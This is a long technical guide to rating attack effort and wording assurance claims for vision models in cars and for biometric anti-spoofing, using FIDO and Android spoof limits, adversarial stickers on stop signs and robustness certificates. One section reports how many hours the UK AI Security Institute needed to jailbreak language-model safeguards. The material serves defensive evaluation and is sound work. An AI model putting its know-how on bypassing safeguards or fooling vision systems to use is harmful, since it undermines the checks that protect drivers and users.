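The levels simplify an older attack-potential scheme called BEAT, which has the five usual factors and a sixth for obtaining the victim's fingerprint or face. The FIDO Alliance dropped knowledge of the target and window of opportunity because anyone can buy the product and study it. It also gives a spoof the level of its hardest factor instead of adding points, so an easy factor can't offset a hard one the way it can in the automotive table. The drawback is that Level B covers both a spoof that a layman can make from a stolen fingerprint image and one that needs a skilled person and specialised tools.

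For each certification, the laboratory chooses six species from Level A and eight from Level B, and it doesn't test Level C. It makes one spoof per species for each of 15 people and tries each spoof ten times, so every species gets 150 trials.

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes Google's own classes for Android phones. The spoof acceptance rate it uses is another name for the IAPAR.

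| Scheme | Level A | Level B | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% per species | 15% per species | – |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% per species | 7% per species | – |
| FIDO Alliance, remote face checks | 7% per species | 7% per species | 4% over all species |
| Android, Class 3 (strongest) | 7% | 20% | 7% over all species, 40% for any one |
| Android, Class 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% over all species, 40% for any one |
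| Android, Class 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% over all species, 40% for any one |

Only the Android limits rise with the attacker's effort. A Class 3 phone may accept a larger share of Level B spoofs than of Level A spoofs, which makes sense if fewer people can produce Level B spoofs.

Mohan (2018) explains in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that most fingerprint readers already accepted about 7% of spoofs, which made 7% a suitable starting limit for faces and irises too. The limit therefore reflects what manufacturers could achieve in 2018, not how much harm an owner can tolerate. The FIDO Alliance's draft of January 2018 was more lenient, allowing up to 20% for most species and up to 50% for the rest. The Alliance moved to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later.

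Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that the limit for the strongest class should be nearer 1%. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) shows that a laboratory could already offer such a test. At Level 2, testers could spend up to $300 on materials for each species of spoof, and a product passed if no more than 1% of the spoofs got through.

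### What the limits let through

An average over species can hide the species an attacker would choose. If a phone is tested on 14 species with equal numbers of trials, and it accepts one Level B species 40% of the time and the other 13 only 4% of the time, its overall average is 6.6%. Assuming that the group limits apply to averages, the phone qualifies for Class 3. It would fail any of the FIDO tests, because they limit the rate for each species separately. For a sign-recognition unit, the engineer should likewise report the success rate of the most effective sticker, since an attacker has no reason to use an average one.

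Two schemes can also give different rates for the same trials. Suppose a laboratory presents a spoof 100 times, and the phone fails to read it 30 times and accepts it six times. The FIDO Alliance counts an unreadable spoof as a failed attack, which gives 6%. Android excludes it from the total, which gives 6/70, or 8.6%. Only the FIDO rate is within a 7% limit.

Chance also affects the result. A product meets the 7% limit for a species if it accepts at most 10 of the 150 spoofs. If its true rate is 10% and the trials are independent, it will still pass about 11% of the time. If its true rate is exactly 7%, it will fail about half the time, and it has to pass on all 14 species. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects suppliers to aim well below the limit. It is stricter with false accepts, where the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit. The same rule for spoofs would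 allow only 7 acceptances out of 150.

The trials aren't independent, because the laboratory tries each spoof ten times. If all ten permitted acceptances come from one person whose spoof works every time, the product still passes, although one owner in fifteen has no protection against that species.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a fake image or video into the software behind the camera. Similarly, an attacker targeting a car would break into its electronics and alter the image on its way to the model.

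For remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance requires a supplier to document its protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents without measuring a rate. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification (CEN/TS 18099), gives laboratories a basis for testing. CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. In April 2025 an international working group circulated ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a standard on the same subject.

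Suppliers already advertise their results. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that Unissey reached a "substantial" level and planned to reach "high" in 2026. SecurityBrief Asia reports that iProov achieved "Ingenium Level 4". In ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*, the Gartner analyst Akif Khan welcomes the specification and says that sensible targets and thresholds would help buyers tell suppliers apart. Until the levels have common thresholds, buyers should ask suppliers how many injections the laboratory tried, how many succeeded, and how much time and equipment they took.

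### Hours spent against language-model safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets around the refusal. A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute tries to find jailbreaks and records how long it takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads this work, focuses on universal jailbreaks, which keep working through the many exchanges that a harmful project needs, so one improper answer doesn't count as a success.

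The team defeated every system it tested, so the systems differ in how much effort it took to defeat them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain categories of request, the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The most recent figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026.

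| Target | Time the team needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models six months apart | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | Davies |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | 5 hours | Davies |
| Safeguards against other harmful content | 10 minutes | Davies |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in May 2026, hacking advice | About 6 hours | The Star |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is 42-fold, which agrees with the institute's 40-fold difference. Davies attributes such gains to engineering work on the safeguards. Across models, general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so a developer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

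The automotive table doesn't reflect this progress. It gives no points for attacks that take up to a day, so an expert with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment scores 6 whether she needs 10 minutes or 7 hours. On the smartcard table, the longer attack scores 7 for identification and the shorter one scores 6. These tables suit attacks that take weeks or months. For safeguards that can be broken within a working day, it is better to report the hours.

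The hours mainly measure identification. Someone who already has a working universal jailbreak can reuse it, perhaps with almost no effort. The hours also reflect one team's experience. Davies says his team had worked on the problem for two years, and an expert new to it would probably need longer.

Access can affect an attack's rating more than time does. The AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements, and Davies names ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 among the systems his team examined with OpenAI. A cooperating developer can tell testers how a safeguard works or exempt their accounts from suspension. If an attack depended on strictly confidential information, its score would rise from 6 to 17 and its feasibility would fall from high to medium, whereas the 42-fold increase in time changes neither. Testers should therefore record, alongside the hours, what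 the developer told them and which protections it switched off.

### Success as a function of effort

Testers can combine the two measurements by treating success as a function of effort. Let S(e) be the probability that an attacker who spends effort e succeeds. Littlewood and colleagues' security function R(e) is the probability that the system survives the same effort, so

S(e) = 1 − R(e).

Because nobody can measure the success rate S at every level of effort e, an engineer can make a table with one row for each band of attack-potential scores. Each row gives the highest success rate she found among attacks scoring no higher than the top of that band. The rate can't fall from one band to the next higher one, because an attacker with more resources can still use the attacks that require less.

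Here are invented results for two sign-recognition units. In both, the easiest sticker that ever worked scores 11.

| Attacks scoring up to | Feasibility of the hardest attack included | Unit A, success per pass | Unit B, success per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | High | 2% | 60% |
| 19 | Medium | 5% | 65% |
| 24 | Low | 40% | 70% |
| 30 | Very low | 90% | 70% |

Both units have a high attack feasibility rating, and with severe impact both get a risk value of 5. But cheap stickers work 30 times as often on unit B as on unit A. If the probabilities are small and both units face the same number of attackers, a successful attack with such stickers is about 30 times as likely on unit B. Unit A is weaker against the best-equipped attackers.

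The table also helps the carmaker choose a defence. Unit A's rate jumps between 19 and 24 points, where an attack using the strictly confidential weights would fall, so the carmaker should protect the weights. Protecting them would do little for unit B, because stickers designed with public information already work most of the time. Unit B needs a better model or a second source of information, such as a map of stop signs.

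A carmaker could also set a limit for each row, as Android does for its levels. For example, it might accept a 1% success rate up to 13 points, 5% up to 19 and 20% up to 24. Unit A would then fail the first and third rows, and unit B would fail all three. These limits would be a judgement about acceptable harm, and the carmaker would have to justify them in its assurance case.

The engineer has to measure the best attack's success rate without overstating it. Suppose she makes ten stickers that each work on 10% of passes, and drives past each one ten times. There is a 52% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times, so the best sticker will often appear to work at least 30% of the time. Android avoids this error by testing in two phases. In the calibration phase, testers look for the position and conditions in which a spoof works best. In the test phase, they fix those conditions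 and measure the rate with new attempts. The engineer can likewise pick the best sticker and then report its success rate using only the passes she makes afterwards.

The number of new attempts determines how precise the rate is. Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a measured 7% would mean a range of 2% to 12%. Its table lists 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours in total for ten people at 30 seconds per attempt. The 385 figure assumes the worst case, a rate near 50%. For a rate near 7%, about 100 independent attempts give the same margin. DiffSign's ten passes per setting would give a margin of about 16 points at that rate, too wide to tell 7% from 20%.

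### Repeated attempts

A success rate per pass understates the risk if the attacker can try again. A sticker that works on 5% of passes works at least once in 20 independent passes with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If each pass takes two minutes, the attacker needs 40 minutes.

The FIDO Alliance uses the same formula for users who enrol several fingers. If the false accept rate for one finger is FAR and the user enrols B fingers, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − FAR)^B, which may not exceed 1 in 10,000. With a FAR of 1 in 50,000, a user can enrol up to five fingers.

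Limiting the number of tries lowers an attacker's overall chance of success. The FIDO Alliance recommends turning these limits off while a laboratory measures spoofs, so its rates apply to a single transaction. A remote face check may allow at most five transactions, and at a rate of 4% per try, an attacker with five independent tries succeeds about 18% of the time. According to Android, Class 2 phones ask for the PIN after three wrong attempts or four idle hours. Three independent tries at the 20% class limit give a 49% chance of success, so the class limits are much less reassuring when several tries are counted.

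All these figures assume independent tries, although Wang and colleagues' stickers worked either on every pass or never. An average of 5% can come from very different patterns. In this table, a target is one sign with one type of car, or one phone owner:

| Pattern behind the 5% average | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target gives way 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| Half the targets never give way, the others 10% of the time | 5% | 20% | 44% |
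| One target in 20 always gives way, the others never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, repeating the attack on one target is pointless. But if any target will do, an attacker who tries 20 different ones has a 64% chance of finding a weak one. The engineer should therefore keep the results for each target separate. The FIDO Alliance test, which has 15 people with ten tries each, provides the data needed to distinguish the patterns, but reporting a single percentage per species discards that data.

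Success rates from repeated trials also need careful reading when they are reported secondhand. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes early tests in which models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times in a row. If a case counted as a success when any of the five tries worked, a 90% result could come from a success rate of only 37% per try (1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90%).

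How much the success rate matters depends on the consequences of a failed try for the attacker. Someone who can drive past a sign every two minutes for a day gets 720 tries, so a sticker that works 1% of the time will work at least once with probability 99.9%, if the tries are independent. The feasibility of that attack depends almost entirely on the effort rating. The success rate matters far more if a failure locks the device, damages the spoof or brings the police. The engineer can account for this by deciding how many tries the window of opportunity allows and reporting the chance of at least one success over that many tries, alongside the rate for a single try.

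### When the testers run out of time

Testers have limited budgets, so an effort table covers only the attacks they could afford to test. The FIDO Alliance certifies products without testing Level C. iBeta limited the materials to $300 per species and estimated six to eight weeks for a Level 2 project. For face readers, Android tests mainly copies of the owner's face. It warns that other patterns might also work, although nobody had shown this for readers that measure depth. An untested row should be marked "not tested", because a zero would imply perfect resistance without evidence.

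The true success rate can be above zero even in a table row where every attack the testers tried failed. By the "rule of three", which the FIDO Alliance uses for false accepts, the upper 95% confidence limit after N independent trials without a success is about 3/N. If 150 spoofs all fail, the true rate could still be 2%.

The same reasoning applies to hours. If a team spends 40 hours on a safeguard without defeating it, that team would have needed more than 40 hours. The average for attackers could still be lower, because the team may have been unlucky. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a mean time to success of 13 hours would leave a 5% chance of 40 hours without success. The result therefore rules out only means shorter than about 13 hours, at 95% confidence. It also doesn't limit how quickly a second team with a better idea could succeed.

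A single success is also weak evidence. If one team defeats a safeguard after 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the mean time runs from about 2 to about 280 hours, on the same assumption. If each of the times behind the 42-fold improvement had come from only one attack, the true factor could lie between about 1 and 1,600. The direction of the change is more credible than its size. Having several teams attack the same model separately would narrow the range.

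Unsuccessful teams have to stay in the calculation. Suppose one team succeeds after 7 hours, a second after 12, and a third gives up after 40. With a constant chance per hour, the best estimate of the mean is the total time divided by the number of successes:

(7 + 12 + 40) / 2 = 29.5 hours.

Averaging only the two successes gives 9.5 hours, which makes the safeguard look three times as weak.

An engineer can check before testing whether the budget is large enough for the rating she hopes to support. An expert who works for a week with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment scores 7 on the automotive table, and the high band extends to 13. If her attacks fail at that level of effort, she has covered only part of the band. For example, she has not tested an expert who works for a month with restricted information, which would score exactly 13. To support a medium rating,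 she also needs to test the other combinations in the high band or give a good reason why more time would not help.

The testers' skill also changes between tests. Davies stresses that attackers and defenders develop together, so 7 hours of attack by a practised team may indicate more resistance than 7 hours by the same team a year earlier. To compare two releases, a developer should have one team attack both in the same period, with the same budget and information. Half the testers should start with the old release and half with the new one, because what they learn on the first will shorten their work on the second.

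## Writing the rating into an assurance claim

The engineer now has an effort score for each sticker attack, a success rate for the best sticker and a record of how long her team searched. A customer or an approval authority will mostly read a one-sentence summary of this, and if she words it carelessly, they will believe more than the tests showed.

### How Common Criteria words resistance

An evaluator following Common Criteria has to determine that the product, "in its operational environment, is resistant to an attacker possessing a Basic attack potential", or a higher potential at higher vulnerability-analysis levels. The level also determines where the evaluator looks for weaknesses.

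| Level | Where the evaluator looks | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | Public sources, such as research papers and websites | Basic |
| VAN.2 | Also the user guidance, specification, design and security architecture | Basic |
| VAN.3 | Also a selected part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-Basic |

VAN.4 and VAN.5 raise the attacker's potential to Moderate and High, respectively. VAN.1 and VAN.2 lead to the same claim about resistance, but the evaluator reads far more at VAN.2, so a reader needs to know the level as well as the claim.

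A developer can choose the VAN level by rating every attack that must not succeed and taking the highest score. The three ways of computing a hiding sticker scored 11, 15 and 22. If all three must fail, the unit has to resist an attacker with High attack potential, which means VAN.5.

The evaluator is not expected to test for weaknesses that need more attack potential than the assurance level covers. If she finds one anyway, she reports it as a residual vulnerability and lists the level and points for each of the five factors. At VAN.2, a sticker attack that works and scores 11 points is a residual vulnerability because it requires Enhanced-Basic potential. The unit still passes and its certificate is correct, even though an expert needs no more than a month to make the unit miss a stop sign.

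Attacks that are harder still may not appear in the report. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, asks evaluators to report only those residual vulnerabilities in the next band up, because they will seldom recognise harder ones. A carmaker would then learn about the 11-point sticker but not the 15-point one, whose maker copies the weights from a spare unit. For a model component, the engineer should list every attack she knows of, whatever its band.

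The words "in its operational environment" also limit the verdict. An evaluator may set a weakness aside if something outside the product, such as a locked room, prevents its use. This exclusion seldom helps with stickers, because anyone can reach a road junction. It may help with the unit's test connection if only the factory can reach it, and the claim then has to name that condition.

### Assurance levels and targets in the car industry

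ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL) and targeted attack feasibility (TAF), has apparently not been published in final form. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, expected publication in October 2025, but the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026). The details below come from people who worked on the drafts or followed them closely, and they may change.

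A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets the rigour of the work on a cybersecurity goal. According to *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025), the level determines which activities are done, their depth and formality, and the independence of the people who check them. The drafts have three levels, where ISO/SAE 21434 has four. Engineers assign the level early, so it should rest on stable facts rather than on a risk value, which can change during development. For independence, *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) proposes requiring no assessment for a CAL1 item, assessment by someone outside the team for CAL2, and assessment by someone outside the department for CAL3.

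A TAF specifies the feasibility grade that should remain once the controls are in place. In Krzeszewski's account, TAF 1 means medium, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. Lightman describes a customer who buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer can ask the supplier for TAF 1 on the communication path without revealing the rest of the architecture, and the supplier is free to choose the controls. According to Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), TAF will appear only in an informative annex, so carmakers and suppliers will have to agree on it by contract.

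A supplier can do well on CAL and badly on TAF, or the reverse. For example, a team can follow every CAL3 procedure and still ship a model that a published sticker attack fools. A TAF is also only a target until somebody tests the model against it, and the contract should state the success rate above which an attack counts as working. Suppose the contract asks for TAF 1 against hiding stickers, and an 11-point sticker works on 2% of passes. Without a stated success rate, the supplier will call this a failed attack and the carmaker will call it high feasibility.

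### A template for a model component

A claim about a model needs seven entries. The right-hand column shows example entries for a sticker that hides a stop sign. The test results are invented.

| Entry | Hiding sticker |
|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | The car drives through a junction because it misses a stop sign that a person could see |
| Attack class | Printed stickers on the face of the sign. Not included: false signs, poisoned training data, attacks on the car's electronics |
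| Highest attack potential covered | Expert, up to a month, public information, easy access, standard equipment (11 points) |
| Success rate at that potential | 3 of 300 passes with the best sticker, so at most 2.6% with 95% confidence. Without a sticker, 0 of 300 |
| Operating conditions | Software version 4.2, 30 to 50 km/h, daylight, dry road, ten full-size signs |
| Evaluation effort | Two experts in the same field, 26 days, 24 stickers from four published methods and six public models |
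| Date | Literature search 1 October 2026, last test 2 October 2026 |

The claim can be written as "By 2 October 2026, two experts using public information and standard equipment had spent 26 days looking for a sticker that hides a stop sign from software version 4.2. The best sticker they found worked on at most 2.6% of passes (95% confidence) in daylight, on dry roads, at 30 to 50 km/h."

The entry for attack potential lists a level for each of the five factors because the sum alone would cover too many attackers. For example, a proficient person with a week, restricted information and moderate access also scores 11. That could be a contractor who knows the labelling rules, and nobody tested what such a person can do. The claim covers only attackers who have no more than the testers had on any of the five factors. Breier and Hou use this comparison for path dominance, and it doesn't depend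 on a points table.

The success rate is for a single pass, but a sticker stays up until someone removes it. If 200 cars of this type drive past in that time, and the passes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the sign is 87% at a success rate of 1% and 99.5% at 2.6%. A claim about the junction rather than a single car would need a limit on how long a sticker stays up, which depends on the road authority.

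The passes may not be independent either. If all three misses happened at the same sign, the miss rate at that sign is 3 in 30, or 10%, and the claim should give that rate as well.

The date entry has two parts because a literature search goes out of date while the tests run. CSEC asks evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final report, and engineers can use the same limit for published attack methods. They also need to name the edition of any standard they cite, because the Common Criteria assurance requirements (ISO/IEC, 2026) reached a fifth edition in May 2026 and the evaluation manual (ISO/IEC, 2026) also has a 2026 edition.

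### The argument in outline

In the assurance case, the claim stands at the top and each part of it has its own support.

- **Claim:** Under the stated conditions, a hiding sticker from an attacker within the tested levels works on at most 2.6% of passes.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** The testers tried the strongest methods such an attacker could find.
    - Evidence: the literature search, the list of 24 stickers and the dated work log.
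    - Assumption: nobody has an unpublished method that works much better.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** The best of those stickers works on at most 2.6% of passes.
    - Evidence: 300 new passes, made after the team had chosen the sticker, with results for each sign.
    - Assumption: the ten signs are typical of the signs the car will meet.
  - **Sub-claim 3:** An attacker within the tested levels cannot get the model's weights.
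    - Evidence: a laboratory's attempts to glitch the chip, and the access list for the weights.
    - Assumption: nobody who has the weights leaks them.
  - **Sub-claim 4:** Other analyses cover the other ways to miss a stop sign.
    - Evidence: the safety analysis for missing signs, and separate claims for false signs and poisoned data.
    - Assumption: the teams responsible keep those analyses up to date.

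Sub-claim 3 is easy to forget because it concerns the chip and the company's own staff. Without it, the test results are still correct, but the 24 stickers don't cover an attacker with standard equipment who gets the weights some other way. The first assumption is the weakest point of the argument. The engineer cannot prove it, and she should expect a reviewer to question it first.

### What a failed search can show

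The template reports what the testers found. This is a much weaker claim than saying that no sticker of 11 points or fewer defeats the unit, because a search can miss such a sticker if the team lacks an idea, chooses the wrong substitute models or stops too early.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. He also concluded that no observation can disprove a claim that a defence is necessary. Suppose a carmaker says that the unit is safe only if the weights stay secret. If the weights leak and two years pass without an attack, the carmaker can still say that the attack hasn't come yet. Herley argued that security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since a new attack can add a defence to the list but no evidence can remove one.

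"No sticker defeats the unit" can at least be refuted, because somebody may produce such a sticker. But a carmaker that leaves the claim vague can dismiss a working sticker by saying that the attacker was unusually skilled, that it was raining or that the software was old. The entries in the template prevent this by specifying the attacker, the conditions and the software version. If another team of two experts uses public information and the same software version, and within a month makes a sticker that works on 30% of passes in dry daylight, the claim is wrong about what such attackers can do.

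The engineer can also estimate how much a failed search should reassure her. Let p be her probability, before the search, that a working sticker exists within the tested levels, and let d be the probability that her team would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that one exists is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the result is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. With d = 0.9, it is 9%. If d is close to zero, she has learned almost nothing from the search, however many days it took.

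She can estimate d by giving the team several units, some of which contain a model she knows to be vulnerable, without saying which. She then counts how many of the vulnerable units the team defeats. A team that defeats six out of ten has a d of about 0.6 for weaknesses of that kind. Its d may be lower for weaknesses that nobody has thought of, which cannot be tested with planted faults.

### What a robustness certificate adds

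For some attacks, an engineer can replace the search with a robustness certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change of a given kind to a given image alters the model's answer.

The simplest kind uses two numbers. Let m be the margin by which the model's score for "stop sign" exceeds its score for the next best label, and suppose she can prove that a change to the image moves this margin by at most L per unit of distance. An altered image at distance r then has a margin of at least m − L·r. This stays above zero as long as

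r < m / L.

If the margin is 2 and L is 0.25 per brightness step, no change of less than 8 steps per pixel can alter the label. The guarantee holds even against methods not yet invented and attackers with unlimited time and full knowledge of the weights. She could therefore write "any" under attack potential in the template.

The attack class, however, becomes very narrow. It leaves out stickers altogether, because they change pixels by far more than 8 steps.

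Another kind of certificate does cover stickers, and it works by voting. Suppose the image is 64 pixels wide and the model classifies 64 overlapping vertical strips, each 4 pixels wide, separately. The label with the most votes wins. A sticker that is w pixels wide touches at most w + 3 of the strips. Each strip it touches can switch from "stop sign" to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two votes. If "stop sign" has 50 votes and the runner-up has 10, the label is safe as long as

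2(w + 3) < 40,

so no sticker up to 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the image, can change it. The proof applies to the finished model, however somebody trained it. It therefore also rules out a poisoned model that reacts to a small yellow post-it on that image.

A proof of this sort covers particular images. The engineer can report the share of test images for which it holds, say 70%, but the camera will see the sign from distances and angles that are not in the test set. The other 30% have no proof but aren't necessarily vulnerable, so she has to test them in the usual way. A proof also doesn't show that the model was right to begin with, since it can hold for a sign the model misreads.

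The proof does not cover how much effort it takes to exceed the certified limit. A layman can cut a sticker a third as wide as the sign as quickly as one a quarter as wide. Other attackers will feed a false image into the car's electronics or replace the model. The certificate can close one attack path completely, and the engineer then rates the next easiest path on the same five factors.

### No credit without evidence

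A supplier may deliver a model with neither a test record nor a certificate. Breier and Hou's rule for the equivalent situation in hardware is that, while the required evidence is missing, the engineer rates the attack as if the component had no resistance.

They also set out how much evidence is required, based on the impact, whether the result extends beyond the attacked unit, and whether anyone has published a comparable attack.

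| Impact | Effect stays on one unit | Effect reaches other units or defeats a basis of trust such as secure boot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Reasoned argument | Reasoned argument |
| Moderate | Reasoned argument | Documented |
| Major or severe | Documented | Demonstrated |

"Documented" means that the engineer has at least a summary of an evaluation that covers the mechanism in the configuration used. "Demonstrated" means that she can review test results for hardware and software representative of production. A published attack raises "documented" to "demonstrated". A description of the countermeasures counts as neither. Breier and Hou cite a cipher with a built-in parity check that failed against laser faults because the laser usually flipped several neighbouring bits at once.

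The rule covers attacks on chips and excludes sensor deception, so applying it to stickers extends it. The reasoning still applies well. Missing a stop sign has severe impact, and every car of the type runs the same model, so a pattern that works on one car will probably work on the others. The engineer therefore needs demonstrated resistance.

Until she has it, she assumes that a sticker computed on a public model hides the sign on every pass, and that the attacker is a follower who only has to print it. The score is 1, the feasibility is high and, with severe impact, the risk value is 5. If the supplier trained the model on adversarial examples and measured a robust accuracy of 57%, she gives no credit for this against stickers, because the test covered only small pixel changes. She also gives no credit for tests on a research prototype unless the supplier can show that the production model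 is the same.

With the invented tests in the template, the engineer could replace the assumed success rate of 100% with one of at most 2.6%, but she might still have to rate the feasibility as high. A sticker that occasionally works still takes only 11 points of effort, so the rating stays at high if she counts any success as a working attack. She can lower it to medium only if the carmaker decided beforehand that 2.6% is too low to count as a working attack, and if the tests also covered the rest of the high band.

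The rule treats a careful supplier and a careless one alike until one of them produces results. This gives the careful supplier a reason to publish, though it seems harsh. The greater difficulty is the amount of testing, since a car may contain dozens of models. Breier and Hou limit the burden by requiring tests only where the impact and reach are large. They checked the logic on ten attacks that had succeeded. That check could show where the logic requires too little evidence, but not where it requires too much.

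### Beside a hardware failure rate

Safety engineers combine failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which faults lead to a harmful event. They add the rates if either of two faults is enough to cause the event, and multiply the probabilities if both faults must occur together and are independent. Suppose the camera electronics fail unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and an engineer wants to add the sticker attack to the same tree. She cannot add a rating of "high" or "low" to that rate, and leaving the attack out amounts to giving it a rate of zero.

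Assigning a number to each grade, such as 10⁻⁶ for medium and 10⁻⁷ for low, would make the arithmetic possible but not correct, because a grade is not a frequency.

Redundancy causes a separate problem. If two cameras independently miss a sign with probability 10⁻⁴ each, both miss it with probability 10⁻⁸. But if both cameras feed copies of the same model, a sticker that fools one may well fool the other. The joint probability on an attacked pass could then be as high as 2.6%, which is 2.6 million times the independent figure. The attack therefore has to enter the tree above the point where the two cameras are combined, as a common cause of both failures.

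There are three honest ways to bring the two kinds of evidence together.

| Approach | What the safety case contains | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments | A reference to the cybersecurity case, without a number | No overall figure, and nobody can compare the two risks directly |
| Conditional claim | The success rate, given that somebody attempts the attack | Leaves open how often anybody does |
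| Bound on attack frequency | A rate per hour | Rests on past behaviour, which attackers can change |

Safety and security are usually argued separately. Pavlitska and colleagues run the two analyses in parallel on the same system description and keep the resulting safety level and risk level separate. They list misreadings caused by adversarial inputs in both analyses, which makes it harder for either team to assume that the other has dealt with them. BSI's *PAS 11281* (2026), a British code of practice, gives recommendations on security risks that could compromise safety in connected vehicles. Separate arguments make it harder to divide a limited budget, because a manager choosing between a better camera and a better model has a figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour for one and a rating of "medium" for the other.

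A **conditional claim** gives her more to work with. Let ν be the number of attacked passes per hour of driving and s the success rate. The attack then contributes ν·s to the rate of missed signs. Nobody knows ν, but the engineer can calculate how large it may become. If attacks may add no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour and s is 2.6%, then

ν ≤ 10⁻⁸ / 0.026 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁷,

or one attacked pass in 2.6 million hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year could meet about 115 attacked passes a year between them. One sticker at a busy junction might use up the whole allowance in a week. Without any estimate of motive, this shows that a success rate of 2.6% is too high if the carmaker wants to treat attacks like hardware faults.

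Fleet experience can give a **bound on attack frequency**. If the same fleet drives 300 million hours and nobody reports an attack, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 3/(3 × 10⁸), or 10⁻⁸ attacked passes per hour. Multiplied by 2.6%, this is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the hardware rate. But on at least 97% of attacked passes the car stops as usual, so the driver notices nothing. If people report only one attacked pass in a hundred, the limit rises to 10⁻⁶ and the contribution to 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the allowance. The rule also assumes that events arrive independently at a steady rate. Hardware faults come close to that, but attacks don't, because one sticker affects every car that passes it and one published pattern can lead to many stickers in the same month.

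The engineer should keep the arguments separate and put the conditional claim in both. She should use the frequency figure as an allowance that the carmaker monitors, and not enter it in the fault tree as a measured rate.

### Errors that need no attacker

A model also misses signs that nobody has tampered with, because of snow, low sun, faded paint or a branch in the way. These misses involve no attacker, so there is no effort to rate. A score of zero would be wrong, since it describes an attack that almost anybody could carry out.

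In their threat analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues gave a medium feasibility rating to two such cases, an unseen object that makes the model fail and a shift in the data that makes it miss a detection. The reason given for both was "rare input", which describes how often the input occurs rather than how feasible an attack is. An engineer can rate the effort an attacker needs to place an odd object on the road, but if the same object falls from a lorry, she needs to know how often that happens. The accidental case belongs in their hazard analysis, which already includes failures to detect objects in unseen conditions.

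These errors can easily outweigh everything else in the fault tree. If the model misses one untouched stop sign in 10,000 and a car meets two an hour, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 20,000 times the hardware figure. Tests can establish a rate of that size, because 30,000 passes without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than one sign in 10,000. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour in the same way would take 300 million hours of driving without a miss.

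This is why the template includes 300 passes without a sticker. If the car had also missed the bare sign three times, the sticker would have had no measurable effect, and the three misses would belong to the safety analysis. With no misses in 300 passes, the miss rate without a sticker could still be as high as 1%, so the tests cannot show that the sticker caused all three misses.

Some cases don't clearly belong to either the security team or the safety team. A football fan who puts a club sticker on a stop sign isn't trying to affect passing cars, but the sticker may keep the model from detecting the sign. The security team can leave this case out because there is no attacker, and the safety team can leave it out because stickers are a security matter. The carmaker can assign the case to the safety team and estimate its frequency by surveying, say, a thousand stop signs, counting those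 with stickers or graffiti, and running photographs of those signs through the model.

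## Re-rating when attacks are published, automated or scaled

A rating reflects what people knew about an attack on the day the engineer assigned it. If someone publishes working attack code the next day, the claim in a car's assurance case may be wrong even though the car has not changed. Breier and Hou note that raters measure elapsed time against current expert knowledge, which changes abruptly when somebody publishes an attack on a family of components. In their hardware examples, that change alone moves the score for time and expertise by up to 16 points, while the medium and low bands together cover only 11.

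Ratings also go out of date in the defender's favour. *LLM in the Middle* mentions attacks that take so long that the stolen data have lost their value by the time the attacker gets them.

### When development effort stops counting

A laboratory that invents a new way to attack a smartcard chip may have to build equipment first. Under the Joint Interpretation Library scheme, the time and expertise spent on the invention count towards the identification score until the attack is "mature". The certification body sets the date of maturity, and JHAS, a subgroup of hardware-attack experts, harmonises it so that laboratories in different countries apply the same rule. After that date, evaluators count only the work of applying the attack to the product under evaluation.

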